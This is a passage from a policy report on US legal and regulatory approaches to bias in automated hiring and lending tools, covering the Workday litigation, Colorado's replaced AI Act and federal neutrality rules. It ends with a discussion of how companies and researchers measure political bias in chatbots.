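The third argument is the most serious, because a disparate-impact claim has to start with a measured difference in outcomes between groups. But Beeler's rulings are partly responsible for the missing evidence, since customers' records might have contained graduation years, which Lin had suggested as a substitute for age.

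The last argument is weaker. According to the plaintiffs, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is fewer than eight offers per 100 applications, so rejection or silence is the normal outcome with or without AI. Mobley's record also can't show what the software did. If each application had an independent 7.6% chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. That could be many people on a platform this large, and a person's applications are not really independent.

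Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person will have to pursue the age claim separately, which few could afford. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

Workday has published one favourable audit, in *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*. An outside firm, Secretariat, examined six months of Workday's own hiring with Spotlight, one of the three features, and reported "no evidence of disparate impact". The analysis covered only applicants for jobs in the New York City area, and only the five types of job with the most applications. It compared people by race and sex, so it has no bearing on the age claim. The confidential tests may be equally favourable, but outsiders have little reason to assume so, because Workday can publish some results and withhold others.

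### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts used its consumer protection law to obtain testing from a lender. On July 10, 2025, the state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest Operations (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The payment is more than four times the theoretical maximum fine for a year under New York's hiring law.

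Campbell alleged that Earnest's lending models disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One disputed factor was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could therefore get different results because of where they studied. If Black and Hispanic borrowers more often attended colleges with high default rates, the factor would lower their scores even if the models did not use race. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reported that Earnest also used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants automatically. One rule excluded people without at least a green card.

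Campbell's legal claim went beyond measured disparities to include the company's alleged failure to reduce the *risk* of unequal harm, including by not testing its models. A regulator that can act on missing safeguards doesn't first need to reconstruct years of lending decisions, the kind of work that has slowed the Workday plaintiffs.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* ended the case by agreement rather than by court order, so no judge ruled on the allegations. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that Earnest must maintain a detailed governance structure for its models, including testing them for unfair disparities. Earnest must also report regularly on its compliance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025).

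These reports go to an official who can reopen the matter, whereas nobody has to check the summaries that New York employers post. But the settlement binds only one company, and borrowers cannot compare its results with those of other lenders. Testing is also harder in student lending than in hiring, because federal rules generally bar lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage loans about their race. Auditors usually have to estimate race from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

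### California's and Illinois's employment rules

California's rules on automated decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing employment discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. New York's law usually covers a tool only if it outweighs the other criteria, but California's rules have no such requirement. The act also protects people on grounds such as age and disability, which New York's required audits leave out.

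The rules make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim that a system discriminated or to the employer's defence, but they do not require a bias audit. Testing is not a complete defence, and its absence does not prove discrimination. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that tested once, found a gap and did nothing could therefore be worse off than one whose test led it to replace the tool.

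Employers must keep their records for four years, including a system's input data and results. This requirement could matter in a case like Mobley's, where the plaintiffs accused Workday of failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024. Investigators can also examine the records when an applicant complains long after a rejection.

The rules count a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, even if software does the screening. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin, in a federal ruling in June 2026, allowed claims against Workday under the California act to go ahead. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. On that basis, even applicants in other states can sue under California law, and Workday can be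 directly liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are liable.

In September 2026, California gave a similar status as evidence to audits done to a standard under SB 813, one of its new laws on AI auditors.

Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against people on protected grounds in hiring, promotion, dismissal and other employment decisions. Employers also may not use postal codes as a stand-in for those grounds and must tell people when they use AI for such decisions. The amendment does not mention audits or give employers any credit for testing, so their main reason to test is to find problems before others do.

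### The federal retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley's case in a 2024 brief, but the federal government has since moved in the opposite direction. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate-impact theory to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The EEOC had already removed its guidance on AI and discrimination from its website in January. In September 2025, it told staff to close the remaining complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. The workers who had filed them could still sue, but at their own expense.

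The administration argues that disparate-impact law presumes discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes, even if everyone had the same opportunity. According to the order, this forces businesses to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid ruinous lawsuits, in conflict with hiring on merit and the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The Justice Department repeated much of this reasoning in its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines.

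Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that an unequal result only begins a case, and an employer can win by justifying its test. They also point out that Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, so a president cannot repeal it by executive order.

The legal reply is sound, and private cases like Mobley's have continued. The administration has a point about incentives, because an employer may find it cheaper to keep the impact ratio above 0.8 than to validate a test. But an employer can often raise the ratio without favouring anyone by race, for example by dropping a question that has nothing to do with the job.

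States have taken over some enforcement of discrimination law. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of state enforcement after the federal government scaled back its own. Colorado passed a broader law, which was challenged in court and replaced.

### Whether liability leads to better audits

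Some lawyers and companies prefer liability to an audit mandate because the risk of losing millions of dollars gives a company a reason to look for real problems, while a small fine encourages it to produce a cheap report. But test results can also help plaintiffs, who could use a low impact ratio on an employer's website as evidence in a lawsuit.

An example with invented figures shows how much publication could matter. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 30% chance that its tool has an unlawful disparity. If the tool does have one and the employer does nothing, there is a 2% chance that future applicants will win $5 million. A test costs $9,000, and replacing a bad tool costs $40,000. If the employer publishes a bad result, it also faces an extra 10% chance of losing $5 million to applicants it has already rejected. The last column adds the expected New York fine for publishing nothing,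 assuming a 1% chance of the $547,500 maximum.

| What the employer does | Expected cost under liability alone | Expected cost with New York's fine |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $30,000 | $35,475 |
| Tests in confidence and replaces a bad tool | $21,000 | $26,475 |
| Publishes the test and replaces a bad tool | $171,000 | $171,000 |

The cheapest choice in both columns is to test and not publish the result, as some New York employers did, according to their auditors. On these figures, publishing would become cheaper only if the city caught and imposed the full fine on more than a quarter of such employers. If the chance of a lawsuit fell from 2% to 1%, not testing would cost only $15,000, and the employer would have no financial reason to test.

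Liability probably leads to more testing, but nobody has shown that the tests are better. Pymetrics paid for an outside audit in 2020, before any law required one, and Workday tested its tools under its lawyers' direction. The pymetrics tool still produced large gaps in some jobs, and outsiders can't see Workday's tests to judge their quality.

Private liability also encourages secrecy. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, advises companies to start every significant audit with a lawyer so that privilege covers the analysis. Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping these privileged audits separate from those done to comply with regulations, and doubts that privilege would protect routine compliance audits. A mandate like New York's therefore produces figures that companies facing private liability tend to hide, and that a rejected applicant can use in court.

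California's rules give employers a reason to disclose their test results. An employer that wants credit for its testing has to show the court the results, which risks losing the privilege over the data behind them. It could test in confidence, fix the tool and run a second test for use in court, but if it also wants credit for how it responded to a problem, it has to reveal the problem.

A law could also protect some tests directly. Federal credit law gives lenders a privilege for certain voluntary tests of their own compliance, provided they correct any likely violations they find. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people with similar finances to apply for the same loan. A bias audit of past lending decisions would normally not qualify, because the lender could calculate the statistics from its existing files.

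## Colorado's AI Act: passed, challenged in court and replaced

In 2024 Colorado passed a law meant to make companies prevent discrimination by their AI systems, rather than leave people to sue after they had been turned away. *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, a blog post by Boudjalis for DCI Consulting, says this made Colorado the first US state to enact a comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that gives people more information about decisions but no longer requires companies to look for bias.

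### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, important decisions about Colorado residents. The decisions concerned education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system was a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and could change the outcome. This definition would have covered many tools that New York's hiring law leaves out because a recruiter's opinion counts as much as the software's score.

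Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. A gap that an employer could justify under existing discrimination law would not have counted.

Deployers also had to:

- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology
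- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a major change to the system
- review each system every year to make sure it was not causing algorithmic discrimination
- notify the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. If a company complied, courts would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need the programme, the assessment or the yearly review if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

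The act did not require a bias audit, if that means a statistical comparison of groups, although some accounts say it required one. Deployers did not have to calculate selection rates, and they could write the impact assessment themselves. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination, but only from information the deployer reasonably had. It also had to list "any metrics" used to evaluate the system, and a deployer that had used none could presumably have said so. The act mentioned audits only in an exemption for banks and credit unions whose regulators already required them to audit their AI for discrimination.

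A deployer could hardly have done the act's yearly review properly without comparing outcomes between groups. The act also required developers to tell their customers how they had evaluated a system for discrimination before selling it. The attorney general could demand documentation of both the reviews and the evaluations, but the act exempted it from the state's open records law. A rejected applicant would have seen only a general statement on the company's website about how it managed the risk of discrimination.

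### Delays and objections

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations on May 17, 2024, and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* by Forman, Glasser and Shah. He objected in particular that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the act's most controversial parts.

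The duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to June 30, 2026. It also convened several task forces, according to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by legislative staff (Vivek, 2026). A working group formed by Polis drafted a replacement based on notices, explanations and human review.

### xAI's lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, challenged the act in federal court, arguing that it compelled speech, was too vague and interfered with interstate commerce. No court appears to have ruled on these arguments, but the act's text shows how strong each one was.

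The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, although courts usually let it require plain facts about a product or service. A list of the AI systems a company uses is factual, but a required public statement on how the company manages "algorithmic discrimination" is harder to defend because it makes the company discuss its product in terms it may reject. The act's duties did not apply where they would violate free speech rights. This clause would have helped the state less than it seems to, because companies would have had to guess which duties they could ignore.

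A company might also argue that its model's output is the company's speech, so a duty to avoid unequal results changes what the company says. This argument is weak for most systems the act covered. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a score has made a hiring decision, and discrimination law has long regulated those. The act also excluded chatbots whose terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used them for an important decision.

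The act's vagueness was a better reason to amend it than to strike it down. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people can't tell what it forbids. The act didn't set a threshold or specify a measure of fairness, and the COMPAS dispute shows that a tool can pass one measure and fail another. But "reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and "unlawful" referred to discrimination law that companies already had to follow. Courts also tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law.

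The commerce argument was probably the weakest. States may not favour local companies or excessively burden trade with other states. The act treated local and outside companies alike and protected only Colorado residents, although a developer selling one model nationwide might have had to change it everywhere to comply. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

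### The federal government's case

On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the case on xAI's side. It alleged that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

The argument about disparate impact repeats the administration's general objection that companies can avoid unequal results only by considering race and sex. But a developer can often narrow a gap just by deleting a question unrelated to the job.

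The argument is stronger if the developer can't find such a question and adjusts scores by race instead. The act did not require that adjustment, because a gap was lawful if the employer could justify it. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing but warned against remedies that impose racial targets. If the Justice Department's broader argument succeeded, it would threaten much of disparate-impact law, including the part that Congress wrote into the main employment statute.

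The department had a better case against the exemption. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI for the sole purpose of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Those words could cover software that invited applicants of one race and ignored everyone else, though the state could argue that they protected only outreach, such as advertising a job to people who rarely apply. Other discrimination laws would still have applied to such software, and a court could have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

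The intervention followed Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump issued in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. It cited Colorado's act as an example, suggesting that the act might force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects. The Justice Department's announcement repeated the phrase. The administration had already retreated from disparate-impact enforcement under Executive Order 14281, and it was now extending that retreat to the states.

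Colorado's act did not require any particular ratio between groups' selection rates. The claim would make sense if the act had required equal rates, since even a perfectly accurate tool may not produce them.

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that makes companies alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. Such a statement gives the agency's opinion, but courts would still decide whether federal law overrides a state's.

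### What the replacement dropped and kept

Legislators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, 2026, and both houses had passed it by May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit may have added urgency, but the working group's draft had already set out a similar approach.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" decisions in most of the areas the original act covered, but it drops legal services.

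| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | Dropped |
| Review for discrimination | Every year | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
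| Notice that a company uses the technology | Directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | A plain description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the system and data on request |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required, except for opinions, predictions and scores |
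| Human review | Part of an appeal, if technically feasible | Required "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The table shows that the 2024 act already included a right to appeal. The legislature kept that right and removed the duties that might have led companies to test for differences between groups.

The new act defines human review more carefully. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the available evidence, and must not simply accept the software's output. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, one supporter argued that people who lose a job or a home because of such technology deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes.

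The act also makes it harder for vendors to avoid responsibility. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs had to persuade a judge that a software company could be liable as an employer's agent. Under Colorado's act, developers and deployers can both be liable under state discrimination law, each according to its share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used its product as intended. Contracts that shift this liability to the other party are generally void. But the act creates no new right to sue. Claimants still have to show that the technology had a discriminatory effect, and they won't have the assessments that the 2024 act would have produced.

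Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify, explain, correct and review. Until 2030, a company usually has a 60-day "cure period" to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take two days a week (0.4 of a full-time post). That is very little for a law covering hiring, lending, housing and insurance. In January 2028 and January 2029, the attorney general must report the number of lawsuits and cure periods.

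### An awkward gap and the status of the lawsuit

The new act does not repeal the 2024 act until January 1, 2027, six months after the old duties were due to begin. On a literal reading, those duties applied from June 30, 2026. The attorney general's August 2026 draft rules cited powers under the 2024 act, which suggests that it was still law. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the 2024 act as one that never took effect, which was true in May 2026.

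The gap may not have mattered in practice. On October 8, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, an article on a small AI news site, that xAI's case was continuing and enforcement was suspended.

Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a law once the state has repealed it, so xAI may have to drop the case or challenge the new act instead. The Justice Department's equal protection claim would be hard to apply to the new act, which contains neither the duty to prevent disparate impact nor the diversity exemption. A compelled speech claim would be easier to apply, since the new act consists largely of required disclosures. But those disclosures are mostly facts about a particular decision, like the reasons that federal law has required lenders to give for refusing credit since the 1970s.

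### The draft rules and the October hearing

The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to adopt rules on explanations and human review. Davis Polk says the act's start date depends on those rules being completed, but the act contains no such condition.

The main dispute is over what it means to "materially influence" a decision. The act says an AI system's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of this test. The broader one excluded only factors with a trifling effect. The narrower one also let a company treat the output as trivial if independent factors "played a significantly larger role". The department chose the narrower version in its revised draft of October 6.

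Even this version covers more than New York's law, which does not apply when a software score has the same weight as the other criteria. In an example from the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an employer weighs a software score equally with interviewers' scores and still has to explain the decision to a rejected applicant. But a company could probably avoid the duties by giving the software a tenth of the weight. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wanted a higher threshold, closer to the one in a separate set of California rules, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

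Colorado's draft also reduces the problem of null compliance. It presumes that the software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw a score or ranking of the person and the outcome was consistent with it. A recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger this presumption, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* points out. The employer would then need evidence of independent judgment. Someone who never receives a notice may still not know to complain, but the presumption would help an investigator who asks for the records.

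Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who independently agrees with the software. That is true, but the reviewer's own notes could rebut the presumption. Crenshaw also wants to exempt software that only applies cutoffs set by people. The exemption would be large, because a fixed cutoff, like the immigration rule that Massachusetts challenged in the Earnest case, can exclude one group far more often than another.

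Under the August draft, a company can't explain a decision by saying that someone failed to meet its "internal standards". It has to name the main reasons, such as a credit score and length of employment, disclose any score it relied on and identify any factor that caused an automatic rejection. A company that cannot explain how the software influenced the decision breaks the law.

The draft requires the human reviewer to be someone who did not make the original decision, whenever feasible. The reviewer may not use automated decision-making technology, and the company has 45 days to respond. The company has to prove that a review would not be commercially reasonable, based on factors such as the harm, the cost and the company's size. Reviews could take substantial staff time in hiring. The average position in the pymetrics study attracted about 2,400 applications, and the tool did not recommend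 about 1,000 of them. If 5% of those 1,000 applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 25 hours of staff time for one vacancy.

At the hearing on October 26, business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The attorney general's office had promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw wanted at least 12 months after the final rules were published. EPIC, a privacy group that submitted comments with two other consumer organisations, argued that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

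The drafts do not restore testing for bias. They allow but do not require companies to give consumers statistics on the software's outputs. The department asked whether developers should have to tell deployers about any tests they performed, with the results, or state that they performed none. Such a rule would be the closest thing to an audit requirement in the new system, although applicants would not necessarily see the results.

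### What an appeal can and can't reveal

An appeal can correct mistakes that a bias audit would miss. A tool with an impact ratio of 1 may still reject someone because a database lists another person's criminal record under their name. Under the new act, that person can learn what data the company used, have it corrected and ask for a new decision. Appeals also help people audits tend to leave out, such as a disabled applicant whose speech the software scored badly or a member of a group too small for reliable statistics.

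But an applicant who appeals sees only the decision in their own case. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.70. Every rejected applicant receives an accurate explanation that their score was below the cutoff. None of the 650 rejected applicants in group B can tell from this that the tool selects their group less often, or that the score may have nothing to do with the job.

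Appeals would barely change the result either. If a tenth of the rejected applicants ask for a review and a fifth of those reviews succeed, the employer accepts 10 more people from group A and 13 more from group B, which raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.71. Even this small rise assumes that both groups are equally likely to appeal.

An example in the August draft shows the limits of a review. A shop's software refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer can then confirm the refusal, and nobody has to check whether the threshold unnecessarily excludes one group. The draft notes that the company may still be liable under other laws.

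Rejected applicants could compare their explanations to look for a pattern, but only people with unfavourable outcomes receive explanations, so they would have no figures for successful applicants. The company has both sets of results, but the act does not require it to compare them by race or sex.

It is uncertain how much testing the 2024 act would have produced. Some companies would probably have written an impact assessment without calculating selection rates. Others might have avoided looking closely for discrimination because they would have had to report any they found. But the yearly review would have given the attorney general a reason to ask how a company knew that its system was not discriminating. Under the new act, a company can explain every rejection accurately and review every appeal on time without learning whether its system discriminates.

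## Federal neutrality rules and the bias testing of chatbots

Hiring software sorts people, so an auditor can count how often it selects members of each group. A chatbot mostly writes text, so if someone asks it whether the minimum wage should rise, the auditor has no selection rate to calculate. The auditor has to decide which questions to ask, who will grade the answers and what a fair answer would look like, and each decision can change the result. The US government nevertheless requires the chatbots it buys to be politically neutral.

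### The order and the budget office's guidance

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
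- Ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order requires neutral models but forbids developers only from "intentionally" slanting them, so it is unclear whether an accidental slant breaks the rule. A model may lean to one side because of the text it learned from, without anyone planning it. Employment law has a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Testing a chatbot's answers can reveal a slant but not the reason for it.

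*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in December 2025, explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. OMB's example of a test is to send the model pairs of prompts on political topics.

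An agency can therefore buy a chatbot without seeing any test of political bias. The memo sets no pass mark and does not require an outside auditor. Each agency decides whether a model complies, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that OMB's section on evaluating models omits system prompts, which implies that reading a system prompt is enough. But a model may not follow a prompt that tells it to be neutral.

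If a vendor fails to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

### What agencies did in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, released a draft contract clause in March. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have let the government test a vendor's system at any time with questions it did not have to disclose. Secret questions make a test harder for a developer to game, but a vendor can't easily dispute a result without knowing the questions.

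GSA softened the clause in June after companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version caps removal costs and requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the vendor owes any. The government must disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding. GSA also dropped the reference to DEI. It took comments until August but does not appear to have adopted a final clause.

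The Department of Energy acted sooner, issuing a letter to its purchasing staff on May 8 (Department of Energy, 2026). The letter has the same title as OMB's memo and includes a clause that applied immediately. Contractors must test their systems for political and demographic bias, check them again every year and give the department a summary on request. If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment. For now, the letter exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

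The department's clause forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, intentionally or not. That makes the test results more important, but the clause does not define a passing result. It is also unclear who writes the questions, because the clause describes them as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites".

### The arguments over the order

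The administration argues that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It also describes a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to celebrate those of people of other races. These examples are strong because anyone can check them without first settling a political argument.

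The order is less convincing where it treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as defects in a model. Scholars disagree about how much these concepts explain. A chatbot that avoided them would give an incomplete answer to someone who asked why an employer selects one group less often than another.

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that "political bias" and "truthfulness" are so disputed that the order makes federal contracts a way to discipline developers. The CBCF, in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to measure ideological bias or avoid sliding into censorship.

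*Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) compares the order to a Chinese standard that bars AI models from violating "core socialist values". The comparison goes too far, because the American order covers only what the government buys. A company can decline to sell to the government, and that option weakens the kind of compelled-speech claim that xAI made against Colorado. But a company with a single model may find it cheaper to change that model for all its customers than to build a separate one for the government.

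### How companies test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
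- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138 for bias, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

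OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people seldom ask about politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic published a different test a month later, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025). *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether one response is better or both are similarly helpful. A model's score is the share of pairs graded similarly helpful.

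| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. The score also does not show which side a model favours, so a model that favours the left in all of its uneven pairs gets the same score as one that favours each side in half of them.

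### Asking the public

In surveys, people rather than a company's software judge political slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's the second most. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

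Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of equally, and as much as possible. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table uses invented figures for a question about gun control.

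| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for gun control | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Argues against it | 38% | 78% | 40 points |
| Gives the best case for each side | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Refuses to answer | 30% | 30% | None |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer the answer that presents each side's case, so that answer counts as neutral instead.

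In the study, 7,434 Americans each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The questions came from Reddit posts on 20 disputed issues. Answers with a paragraph for each side had an average approval gap of less than 5%, and their approval was less than 10% lower than that of answers that took the reader's side. Without special instructions, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal overall, and Grok did not.

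Grok's maker, xAI, had the second most left-leaning models in one survey and the only model without a liberal lean in the other. The researchers tested different versions with different questions, so the model or the method could explain the different results.

### How prompts and graders change the result

A vendor that asks mild questions will get a better score than one that asks angry ones, as OpenAI's results show. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a well-known political quiz in 300 different set-ups. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format are smaller choices, but they all significantly changed a model's measured political position.

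Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote passages arguing for, arguing against and staying neutral. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's passages for and against. By the study's figures, differences between individual prompts, which varied in genre and focus as well as wording, accounted for 88% of the variation, language for about 7% and the choice of model for only about 1%. If an agency compares two chatbots with a handful of questions, the differences it finds may come mostly from the questions it chose.

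One remedy is to measure how much a model's answers change with wording alone. *Poli-Bias* (2026) asks models to analyse legally equivalent conflicts with the countries swapped, then repeats the test with the same countries and a reworded opening sentence. If rewording changes the answers as much as swapping the countries does, the test has not shown bias towards a country.

The choice of grader is another source of disagreement. Amayuelas and colleagues also used a version of Anthropic's paired test, and had three AI graders from different companies judge the same pairs. The graders rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs as even-handed, so the strictest found about five times as many uneven pairs as the most lenient. With all three graders, however, the models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change.

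Anthropic checked its own grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because graders that call most pairs even-handed will often agree by chance. If each of them called 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

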